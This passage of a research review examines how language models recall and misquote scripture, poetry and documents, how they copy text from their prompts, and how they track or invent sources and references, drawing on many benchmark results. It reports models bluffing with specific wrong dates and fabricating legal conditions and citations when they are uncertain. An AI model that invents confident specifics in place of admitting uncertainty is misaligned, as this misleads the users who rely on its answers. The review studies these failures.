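Kalai and colleagues point out that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". In one of their tests, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew the date. Quotations probably make this worse, because a phrase like "opened to carts on 9 May" needs a year after it, and quotations in the training text very rarely stop there to say that the writer has forgotten the year.

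The tendency to guess varies between models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) tested an intervention meant to make ten open models abstain more. At moderate strengths, it lowered the rate of false commitments in all ten. In a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the rate fell from 38% to 15%, but in a Gemma model of the same size it fell only from 43% to 41%.

*IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which tests language models on Islamic law, found that they fabricated material most often when the answer depended on exact wording. When asked to list the conditions of a legal rule or say how two rules differ, they did so in 50 to 70% of cases on average. They were much better at discussing abstract principles. When they could not recall the exact conditions, they made up plausible ones instead of expressing uncertainty.

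### Models reciting scripture and poetry

Texts that many people know by heart make good tests of quotation, because experts can check every word. In *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025), experts in Islamic studies checked what six models quoted from the Quran and from hadiths, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, in answer to 251 questions. Wrong vowel marks counted as errors, since they can change the meaning.

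| Model | Quran quotations correct | Hadith quotations correct |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 84.1% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned, with a search tool | 82.0% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 65.3% | 38.2% |
| Jais 13B | 41.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 0.5% |

All six are small models, so the table is weak evidence of how the best current ones perform. Models specialized in Arabic did far better than general models of similar size. Every model did worse on hadiths, and Mubarak and colleagues suggest this is because the hadith collections are much larger and less uniform than the Quran.

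About a third of the incorrect quotations in the test set were altered versions of a real verse or hadith, and the experts supplied the correct text for these. They marked the rest as wrong without a correction because no real text was close enough.

*GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested models on poems by Hafez and Saadi, two of the most quoted poets in Iran. The models were given the first half of a couplet and asked for the second, without web search. GPT-5.2 completed 44.5% of the Hafez couplets but only 2.6% of the Saadi ones. On line pairs from Shakespeare's sonnets, GPT-5.2 completed 92.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 96.3%.

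The models were much better at recognizing a line than at producing it. When GPT-5.2 had to choose among three lines, it picked the right one 92.9% of the time for Hafez and 85.5% for Saadi. The wrong options had the same metre and came from the same poet, so the model couldn't have eliminated them by rhythm alone. It apparently held a lot of information about Saadi's wording that it couldn't use to recite his lines.

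The most common failures in *GhazalBench* were invented continuations, prose paraphrases, incomplete lines and lines from another poem. A wrong name in an otherwise perfect line isn't among them, partly because the test counted a line as successful if no more than 20% of its characters differed from the original. A 32-character line could have six wrong characters and still pass, so a line with a short wrong name would often pass too.

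An informal test of Bible recall had similar results. Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024) summarizes a benchmark by Ben Kaiser, in which large models such as Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o quoted accurately in all six tasks. Medium-sized models kept the meaning of the verses but didn't always get the words right. Small models often mixed up translations or made up text.

How exactly a model recalls a text seems to depend heavily on how widely the text circulates. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) asked nine models to continue well-known riddles word for word. All nine gave "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost exactly, but there were others that no model could recite. In one book that *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examined, some of the most strongly memorized passages were exact quotes from a speech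 by Malcolm X, Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech and the King James Bible. Other books and websites quote these lines too, so the models may have learned them from many copies.

Even small models can recite whole poems after enough repetition. *Schrodinger's Memory* (2024) fine-tuned models with 0.4 to 1.7 billion weights on about 2,000 poems, making 100 passes through the set. Given a poem's title and author, the best models could then recite nearly all of them. Wrong details are therefore not inevitable, although few passages in ordinary training text are repeated that often.

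### Whether names and numbers go wrong more often

None of these recitation tests sorts the wrong words by type, so they can't show whether names and numbers go wrong more often than other words. *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?*, from IslamicEval 2026, describes a new edition that separates verses, the text of hadiths, the chain of people who passed a hadith on, and the claimed source. This will help locate errors in narrators' names, but it won't distinguish a wrong number from a wrong verb within a verse.

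Some evidence suggests that language models are weak on exact details. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) describes a model that often found the right subject area but missed the exact person, date or source. But the paper examines errors chosen as representative and doesn't count how often the model got other kinds of words wrong. Its examples also come from answering questions and checking answers, not from reciting.

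There is evidence against it as well. The edits that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found in *The Great Gatsby* were typically to spelling, punctuation and minor syntax. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that several near-verbatim outputs kept precise timelines and names with very few changes.

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, found that names and numbers can be among the first words a model memorizes. They trained a model with 355 million weights repeatedly on the same Wikipedia text and checked after each pass which tokens it predicted correctly. It memorized nouns, proper nouns and numerals noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives. They suggest that names and numbers help to identify a passage. In support, they found that a model memorized faster when each training passage began with a unique number.

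However, they compared numerals only with verbs and adjectives, not with punctuation or words like "the" and "of", which make up much of any sentence. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* also casts doubt on their explanation, because shuffled passages were usually harder for models to memorize than ordinary ones, even though they contain many rare word combinations that could identify them.

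They also found that the model learned what part of speech came next before it learned the exact word, which fits near-quotes well. If it stopped learning a passage at that stage, it could predict that a number follows "collected" but not that the number is 312. Its output would then contain a number in the right place with the wrong value.

The finding that most edits are trivial is also compatible with a high risk for facts, because most tokens aren't facts. Suppose 100 recited passages have 50 tokens each, of which five are names or numbers, and researchers find 30 trivial edits and 20 wrong facts. The rate of trivial edits would be 0.7% (30 in 4,500 tokens), and the rate of wrong facts would be 4% (20 in 500), so a fact token would be six times as likely to go wrong. Counts of edits therefore can't show which type of token is more at risk unless the number of tokens of each type is also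 known. Readers' impressions are even less reliable, since people notice a wrong year much more easily than a missing comma.

### Errors that were already in the training text

Sometimes a model misquotes a text because its training data contains misquoted copies. If eight copies of the Ostrey sentence gave 1847 and four gave 1849, a model that had learned the copies perfectly would write 1849 a third of the time when sampling. If the wrong version were more common, greedy decoding would produce it every time. The output would be an exact quote of a bad copy, but a test that compared it with the original would count it as a near-quote.

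Different editions can have the same effect without anyone having made a mistake. Two translations of the Bible often begin a verse the same way and then diverge. A model could follow one for half the verse and then switch to the other, producing a version that appears in no Bible. This is one possible explanation for the mixed translations in Kaiser's test. Different wordings of a hadith could also blend this way.

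For open models such as OLMo, researchers can test this by searching the training text for the wrong version. If they find the exact sentence with 1849 in it, memorization explains the error. If they find 1849 only in other sentences about bridges, competition is more likely. They can't check most commercial models this way because the developers don't release the training data. Variant texts can't explain all false output, since the proof by Kalai and colleagues shows that models can produce errors even when the training text has none.

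### Whether gist explains the errors

Fuzzy-trace theory counts exact numbers as verbatim information, so a model that writes 1849 instead of 1847 has lost some verbatim memory. Gist memory could explain why the wrong year falls in the same decade, but it doesn't easily explain why the model kept the surrounding words, which people usually forget along with the number.

Ordinary prediction can explain why the most predictable words in a near-quote match the original, but it can't explain a phrase like "rowed out to watch", so the model must have remembered part of the frame verbatim.

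*GhazalBench* tests more directly whether models rebuild wording from meaning, because some of its prompts included a prose explanation of the couplet. If models do this, the explanation should help them complete the couplet. For Hafez, the original explanation raised GPT-5.2's completion rate from 44.5% to 51.6%, but a reworded one left it at 44.5%. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that the explanations helped partly because they shared words with the poem. A reworded explanation did make it much easier to pick the right line from three options, but a reader who had never seen the poem could also do that by matching the line to the explanation.

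Gist-like errors do occur elsewhere. The prose paraphrases in *GhazalBench* and the medium-sized models' versions of Bible verses have roughly the right meaning in the wrong words. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that AI answers more often left out details such as a hadith's number than made up content outright. Whether a model drops a detail or replaces it may therefore depend on what the user asks for, since an ordinary answer can omit a number but omitting it from a quotation would leave a gap.

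An experiment could separate these explanations by planting invented passages in a model's training text, as Wei and colleagues did for the Hubble models. Some passages would have a rival, meaning a similar passage about another bridge with a very different date. Others would exist in two versions. The researchers would then record which wrong years the model produced:

| Cause of the error | Expected wrong years |
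|---|---|
| Gist of the date | Close to the true year |
| Competition with a similar passage | The rival's year, however far away |
| Common completions | The same years that a model trained without the passage would give |
| Variant text | The variant's year, about as often as the variant occurs |

The choice of years would matter because models split numbers into tokens. If 1847 is split into "184" and "7", a mistake in the second token always gives another year in the 1840s, which would look like memory for the decade. A true year of 1850 avoids this problem, because someone who remembered roughly when the bridge opened might well say 1849, but a model that got only the last token wrong would give a year from 1851 to 1859.

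The passages should also contain unusual words that aren't names or numbers, such as "ochre" for the colour of the bridge's lamps, and these should be as hard for the model to predict as the years. If the model got "ochre" wrong as often as "1850", then facts would go wrong only because they are hard to predict. If it got the years wrong more often, something about numbers would still need explaining. The researchers could also ask the model for each date in a differently worded question. A model that wrote 1849 in the quotation but answered 1850 would have kept the fact but failed to use it when quoting.

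## Recall of text that is in the prompt

A model can quote a passage it never saw in training if the passage is in its prompt, because attention lets it look back at the text and copy. Suppose a user pastes in the page with the Ostrey sentence and asks for a quotation. The model has written "The Ostrey Bridge opened to carts on 9 May" and now needs the year. Two attention heads in different layers can supply it:

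1. As the model reads the page, the earlier head adds to each token's position a record of the token before it. The position of "1847" now holds the information that "May" came just before.
2. At the "May" the model has just written, the later head looks for a position with a record of a preceding "May". It finds "1847" and makes that token more probable.

Researchers call the later head an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes this pair of heads in two-layer models and argues that induction heads also matter in large models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer isn't enough because "1847" and the second "May" share no information until the earlier head has run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models but follows the same principle. If the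 page mentions May more than once, a head can match several recent tokens, such as "9 May".

Copying from the prompt works for any string of tokens, including one that never appeared in training. The string needs to appear in the prompt only once, whereas recall from weights usually takes many exposures during training.

### Separate heads for wording and meaning

Some attention heads copy single tokens, and others copy the meaning of a whole word. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for both kinds in four models. They used prompts that repeated a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and then inserted each head's output into a prompt without the repetition. A head was copying tokens if its output made the next token more probable, and was probably copying the whole word if its output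 made the second token of "waxwing" more probable before the model had reached the first. Few heads scored high on both tests.

Switching off the two groups in Llama 2 7B had different effects:

| Heads switched off | Copying nonsense | Copying English words | Translation, synonyms, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Still works | Still works |
| Concept heads | Still works | Still works | Gets worse |

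This is a double dissociation. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but removing the token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia 6.9B.

With 32 token heads switched off, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it had been able to copy, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a single line that was meant to do the same thing. The concept heads also seem to carry meaning independently of language. The researchers took these heads' outputs from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, and the model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

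These results resemble fuzzy-trace theory more closely than anything found for recall from weights. However, they concern how a model moves information from its prompt to its output, and the same weights could store both the wording and the facts of its training text. Feucht and colleagues also didn't test dates. A model might copy a year split into two tokens as a unit, as it does "waxwing", or one token at a time, as it does nonsense. Damage to the token heads could make it get the year wrong mainly in the second case.

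### Repeating a list of nouns

Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, measured how well models use earlier wording without asking them to copy anything. In their short texts, Mary writes down a list of nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. The second list contained the same nouns in the same order, the same nouns in a new order, or different nouns. The researchers calculated the surprisal of each noun, $-\log_2 P$, which is high when the model gives the noun a low probability. They then compared the lists, leaving out the first noun of each:

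$$\text{repeat surprisal} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean surprisal in the second list}}{\text{mean surprisal in the first list}} .$$

They tested two transformers, the attention-based design that most current language models use. For lists of ten unrelated nouns, the medians were:

| Model | Same order | New order | Different nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on about 8 million web documents | 2% | 58% | 96% |
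| Similar model, trained on a smaller collection | 88% | 92% | 99% |

The 58% shows how strongly GPT-2 relied on the original order. If each noun had a surprisal of 12 bits in the first list, 58% would be about 7 bits. A reader who remembered all ten nouns but expected no particular order would average only $\log_2(9!)/9$, or about 2 bits. GPT-2's surprisal was higher because it gave most of the probability to the noun that had come next in the first list.

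GPT-2's performance hardly changed when the text between the lists grew from 26 to 435 tokens, but it did depend on learned attention. An untrained model showed no benefit from repetition. Scrambling GPT-2's attention weights raised its repeat surprisal from 3% to 90% for lists of related nouns, and the scrambled model no longer distinguished the original order from a new one.

Older recurrent networks read a text in order and compress everything so far into a state of fixed size, so they can't look back at individual words. The LSTM in this study showed a 5% drop in surprisal after 26 tokens, and only when the nouns in a list belonged to one category, such as birds. The drop was about as large when the nouns came in a new order. The LSTM therefore seems to have kept the topic of the list, which Armeni and colleagues describe as a semantic gist, but lost its wording.

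Comparing the LSTM with GPT-2 exaggerates this contrast, because GPT-2 was trained on far more text. The fairer comparison is with the weaker transformer, which was trained on the same collection as the LSTM and predicted ordinary text about equally well. Repetition helped that transformer only modestly too, but it retained some information about order.

A follow-up, *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak, 2024), tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights at 18 points in training. Verbatim retrieval appeared suddenly after about 1 billion of the 300 billion training tokens and, in all but the two smallest models, levelled off at about 4 billion. By the end of training, repetition removed about 80% of the surprisal in the two smallest models and nearly all of it in those with more than 31 million weights. Early in training,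 the models retrieved concrete nouns such as "whisky" better than abstract ones such as "respite", but this difference almost disappeared in the larger models. Even small models can thus copy a short list, whereas verbatim recall from weights keeps improving at much larger sizes.

### Word lists that cause false memories in people

Two studies from 2025 gave models the Deese-Roediger-McDermott word lists, which lead people to falsely recognize a theme word that isn't on the list, such as *chair*, close to 80% of the time. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, concluded that larger models aren't susceptible to this error. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, reported that models had false memories like those of people.

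| Study | Model | Missing theme words accepted | Other new words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| | Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| | Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |

The results conflict much less than the conclusions. GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 11.4% of theme words, which is between the rates for two small models in the other study and far below the human rate. Each test by Cao and colleagues contained only eight theme words from the studied lists, so GPT-4.1 made slightly less than one such error per test. Cao and colleagues called the pattern human-like because GPT-4.1 accepted theme words more often than other new words. Their two smaller models never wrongly accepted theme words.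 OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1's size, so its result doesn't clearly contradict the claim about larger models either.

The procedures also differed. De Langis and colleagues averaged over 30 versions of the prompt and asked about one word per message, while Cao and colleagues used one prompt per model and a 48-word test. These differences could easily matter, given that even the closely related Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% and 6.8%.

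Neither study tests memory quite as the human experiments do, because the lists stay in the prompt and the model can still read them when it answers. Many of the lists also come from a well-known 1995 paper, so a model may have learned in training which word each list leaves out.

### Mixing up details from the same text

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues is more relevant to near-quotes. GPT-4.1 read 980 invented pairs of objects and locations, then judged whether test pairs had been among them. Half the test pairs combined an object and a location that had both appeared, but not together. GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 16.9% of these recombined pairs when each item belonged to only one of the original pairs, and 52.5% when each belonged to 20. It recognized at least 97% of the true pairs in both cases.

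False acceptances also rose from 12.7% near the beginning of the test to 64.9% near the end, while recognition of true pairs stayed high. Hintzman's MINERVA 2 would make similar mistakes because it adds up a probe's similarity to everything in memory. On a page that lists dozens of bridges, a language model might likewise attach a real date to the wrong bridge. However, the experiment tested recognition, and a language model writing out a sentence has the surrounding words to guide it.

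*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) reports a related effect in GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion weights. GPT-J was given a list of facts such as "Paul has a guitar" and later asked what Paul had. Repeating "Humpty Dumpty" between the facts and the question lowered accuracy slowly. Adding the same people's occupations lowered it much more, although these facts did not contradict the earlier ones.

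### Copying exactly from long documents

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to find and reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and computer code, and to copy long random keys. Apart from some differences in spacing, a single wrong character counted as a failure. The table gives the share of exact answers:

| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys |
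|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0% | 77.2% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.3% | 80.0% | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 77.2% | 80.4% | 67.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 248 of 250 keys perfectly, even though the keys had no meaning to help it. Its failures on contracts are therefore unlikely to come mainly from trouble with copying tokens. The contract task also required a model to find the right clauses, start and stop in the right places, and put the text into a structured format. Fine-tuning another model, Ministral 8B, on 658 examples raised its score on this task from 19.1% to 98.6%, which suggests that it could already copy but didn't reliably produce what the test required.

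Models do sometimes change the wording as well. To see where, Zhang and colleagues calculated the difference between the score of the correct source token and that of its strongest rival:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{source}} - \max_{v \neq \text{source}} s_v .$$

For most correctly copied tokens, $\Delta$ was large and positive. Substitutions typically happened where it was slightly below zero. In one key, a model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied everything around it correctly. Models also ran past the end of a passage when $\Delta$ was still slightly positive for the next source token. Adding a constant to $\Delta$ raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three kinds of real document only from 58.0% to 59.5%, because it prevents substitutions but also makes the model less likely to stop where it should.

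Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of the failures were changed words, or whether names and numbers changed more often than other tokens, so the contract scores are not rates of misquotation.

Text is harder to find in a longer input. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) hid a seven-digit number in filler text of up to 64,000 tokens, 16 times the length used in pretraining. A model with ordinary attention retrieved the number 49.7% of the time, and a built-in copying mechanism raised this only to 54.8%. In a model whose attention reached back 256 tokens, the same mechanism raised retrieval from 14.3% to 99.4%. Even when a model finds the text, it may not copy it exactly. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that ordinary training doesn't ensure exact output over long stretches, and that training models to be helpful and concise may encourage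 them to summarize.

### When the prompt and the weights disagree

Text in the prompt and knowledge in the weights can both raise the scores of possible next tokens. Suppose the prompt gives a date as 1849 but the model memorized it as 1847. If copying adds 5 to the score of 1849 and memory adds 3 to the score of 1847, the model favours 1849 by $e^2$, or about seven to one. If the date were famous and memory added 7, the model would favour 1847 by the same ratio.

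Experiments on capital cities are consistent with this. Armeni and colleagues report that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found Pythia models more likely to ignore a false capital in the prompt when the real one was common in the models' training data. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller found a similar tendency in their 2026 tests.

Those experiments used factual questions, and ignoring a false statement can be the right way to answer one, but a faithful quotation has to keep the source's mistake. The copying tests provide little evidence about whether models do so, because the contracts and keys weren't chosen to contradict anything the models knew. The "Ipv" error even goes against the simplest version of the idea, since "IPv" is the usual spelling in writing about internet addresses and memory should have favoured it. A better test would be to change one word in a famous passage, ask a model to copy the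 altered version and count how often it restores the original.

### Copying during recall from weights

A single answer can mix recall from the model's weights with recall from its input, because everything the model has written becomes part of its input. If it recalls the date 1849 from its weights in the first paragraph, induction heads can copy that date into the third. A wrong date that stays the same throughout an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model stored it firmly.

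Copying can make a passage look memorized, too, as with the repetitive text that Huang, Yang and Potts found among apparently memorized passages.

The nouns and keys in these experiments were in the prompt, so success at copying them is not evidence for or against separate verbatim and gist stores in the weights. The token and concept heads could still be relevant if recall from the weights also uses them. Researchers could test this by switching off the token heads and asking the model to recite a memorized passage. If it paraphrased the passage, that would mean the token heads help the model quote exactly, but the wording itself could still be stored elsewhere.

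## Whether a model knows where a statement came from

A person who gives 1849 as the date of the Ostrey Bridge may have read that year in a book about another bridge and forgotten which book it was. Psychologists use the term "source memory" for memory of where one learned something. A language model needs something like it to cite a source without searching for one, but ordinary training does little to provide it.

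### How people work out a source

The main account of source memory in people is *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993). In an encyclopedia article of the same name, Johnson and Mitchell explain that people infer a memory's source from its qualities, because memories don't usually include a record of where they came from. Memories of real events tend to include more sights, places and times, while memories of imagined events tend to include more of the thinking that produced them. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a news story that someone remembers hearing but not seeing, which probably came from the radio rather than television.

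When these qualities don't settle the question, people choose a plausible source. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such guesses are often right, but they fail when a source publishes something out of character.

In a standard experiment, participants learn made-up facts, each from one of two people, then try to recall each fact and who told them. Because the facts are invented, anyone who claims to have read one in a newspaper must be wrong. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) used this kind of test to study ageing, which may impair memory for sources more than memory for facts.

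People can also supply a source for something that never happened. Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024), in *False memories in forensic psychology*, report that people who falsely remember the missing theme word from a DRM list can name the voice they think spoke it. Source errors explain the misinformation experiments better than gist does. A person who remembers a yield sign from a misleading question only has to think it came from the original scene. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023), in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, describe source errors as one of the most popular explanations of false memories caused by suggestion.

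### Source information in training text

A language model learns to predict titles and authors' names in the same way as any other text. Suppose the Ostrey sentence comes 6,000 tokens into a local history. The title on the first page hardly helps the model predict "1847", so training does little to link the two. If the training procedure cuts the book into shorter pieces, most of them won't include the title.

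A title usually comes before its text, so training mainly teaches a model to go from title to claim. Citing requires going from claim to title, and the reversal experiments of Berglund and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn this direction automatically.

Some text, such as scholarly prose, book reviews and collections of quotations, gives a source next to a claim. A model can also infer a likely source from style and subject, much as people do. But a model that correctly attributes a line to *Hamlet* may have learned the attribution from a hundred websites that quote the line. It would then have learned the attribution as a fact like any other, without any record of where the line appeared in its training data.

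### Telling the prompt from the weights

Models can sometimes report whether an answer came from the prompt or their weights. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, such as "What is the capital of France?" They then asked each model whether its answer came from the document ("context") or its own knowledge ("knowledge"). Between the two questions, they changed the values the model had stored while processing the earlier text.

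Deleting or replacing the document's values never changed the report. The researchers then took two runs in which the model had answered "Paris", one with a supporting document and one with an irrelevant document. When they copied the values for the question and answer from one run into the other, the report changed every time. The models were therefore relying on information left over from answering, not on rereading the document.

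That trace may record only that a supporting document was available, because a model given "The capital of France is Paris" reports "context" as its source even though it could probably have answered without it. Afendulev and colleagues also kept only runs in which the model had first given the expected answer and report, so the results don't measure how accurate such reports are in general. The label "knowledge" covers all of the training text, so it doesn't identify a particular document. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that information from the prompt and from the weights travels through largely distinct attention circuits, but this doesn't show which training document the information came from.

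Models can also lose track of who said what in a conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human test in which the experimenter supplies the second word of some pairs and the participant makes up the second word of the others. Six open models worked through a block of pairs and then judged the source of each second word. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the words they had been given but only 38% of the words they had produced, below the 50% expected from guessing. They often credited their own words to the user, a mistake people also tend to make with word pairs.

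### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to store the sources of facts in a model's weights. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on all the documents, then trained it to answer questions with citations for half of the documents and tested it on questions about the other half.

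The position of the identifier made a large difference. Placing it once at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the document as a whole and not to any single fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. With random eight-digit identifiers, which give no clue about the people in the document, the figure was still 39.8%.

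A single identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document between its answer and the citation, because the recited wording served as a cue for the source. Copying facts into other training documents improved the answers but not the citations, which improved only when the researchers reshuffled the sentences within each document.

These documents were much simpler than real text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with titles as identifiers. Their simplest method, passive indexing, added the title at the end of each piece of text. Active indexing also added generated questions and answers, some of which named a document and asked about its contents, while others required an answer with the titles of its sources. The table gives the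 share of citations that were correct for Qwen-2.5 7B:

| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indexing | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Passive indexing | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Active indexing | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Wikipedia articles are easier to cite because the title is often the name of the thing the question is about. For scientific papers, active indexing raised correct citations from 0.6% to 32.6%, while the answer score rose only from 65.9 to 66.6. The model could already answer many of these questions without being able to name the source.

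GPT-4.1 showed an even larger gap on the papers, with an answer score of 93.0 and no correct citations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-4.1 could write any title, while the trained models could choose only from the real ones. The test also counted a citation as correct only if it named the paper the question came from, even if another paper supported the answer.

Repetition alone taught the model to match documents to their titles, but this was almost useless for citing. In a separate test on the fictional documents, more passes through the training text raised the model's accuracy at naming the title of a full document from 27.0% to 74.6%, while its accuracy at naming the title after answering a question fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the two figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite a biography but not answer questions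 about it.

Even a correct citation of this kind is a learned link between a claim and a title. If the researchers had attached the wrong title to every document, the model would presumably have learned to cite the wrong titles. The method can make citations much more useful, but it doesn't give the model a record of which text it learned the fact from.

### How often models invent references

In 2023, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 55% of the references that GPT-3.5 supplied in one test were entirely fabricated, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Newer models still fabricate many references when they can't search:

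- Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models in four fields and found rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model did worse when asked for recent references than for foundational ones.
- Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models.
- *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every detail.

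These rates depend on how a study checks the references. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references with no match in the databases, eight turned out to be real.

The best current models do far better on one kind of legal citation. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked models questions about Thai law and checked whether the sections they cited from memory existed. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. But sections of a law are numbered in order, so a wrong number will often belong to a real section. The check also doesn't show whether the section supports the answer.

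Invented references have also reached published research. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They treated the share of unmatched references from before language models became common as ordinary error. They estimated from the later increase that four collections of papers would gain 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. Future models may train on some of these papers and learn the false references as if they were real.

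### How a model assembles a reference

If a user asks for a scholarly source on the Ostrey Bridge, a model might begin with the surname of someone who writes about bridges, continue with a typical title such as "Bridges and Tolls, 1750–1850", and then add a suitable journal and year. Each part plausibly follows the one before, but five plausible authors, ten titles, four journals and twenty years make 4,000 combinations, of which perhaps one or two are real publications.

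The invented references fit this account. In the 2023 test, they always combined a real journal with a non-existent article. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference named real authors, those authors had published 68.8% more than authors named in comparable real references, as one would expect if a model tends to produce names that are common in its training text. Other invented references named invented authors. The biomedical study found that models rarely repeated fabrications already in the literature, so most of these errors were probably not copied from a bad reference in the training text.

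A model can also cite a real paper but get a detail wrong. In the biomedical study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but gave the correct authors less than half as often.

A model can even get the title of a real work slightly wrong. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), GPT-5.1 filled in missing citations in scientific text, and 70.5% of them matched a database. In a sample of 100 titles that didn't match, 51 were inaccurate titles of real works, 28 were fabricated, and 21 were correct titles that the matching had missed. If the sample was typical, about 15% of all the citations gave a real work the wrong title and 8% were fabricated.

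### Whether a model can recognize its own inventions

In 2023, Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai tested whether a model could detect its own invented references without looking anything up. In one method, they asked the model several times, in separate conversations, who wrote a work it had cited. The answers tended to agree when the work was real but tended to differ when the model had invented it, because it had no stored authors to recall.

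Repetition also helped identify real references in Naser's tests of newer models. When a model was asked the same thing three times, 88.9% of the references it gave at least twice were real. Of the references that at least three different models gave, 95.6% were real.

Agreement works less well for a real but obscure work, which a model may recall only once. It also fails when a model is consistently wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 might be when it names Kaplan as an author of "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". A real reference that several models agree on may still be irrelevant to the claim.

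Models could use such signs of uncertainty to decide when to decline, but only two of the 26 models in the biomedical study ever declined to give a reference. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about half the time and had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26, measured over all its responses.

### Tracing an output from outside the model

Researchers with access to the training text can look for a source themselves, but they first have to decide what they mean by one. Suppose the training text contains the local history of Ostrey, a county guide that also dates the bridge to 1847, and an account of another bridge that opened on 9 May 1849. The model then produces the near-quote with 1849:

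| Question | Likely answer | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which text contains the words? | The local history, apart from the year | Match the output against the training text |
| Which text supports the claim? | None of them | Read the documents and compare the dates |
| Which text caused the output? | The local history for most of the wording, and perhaps the other bridge for the year | Retrain without a text, or estimate its influence |

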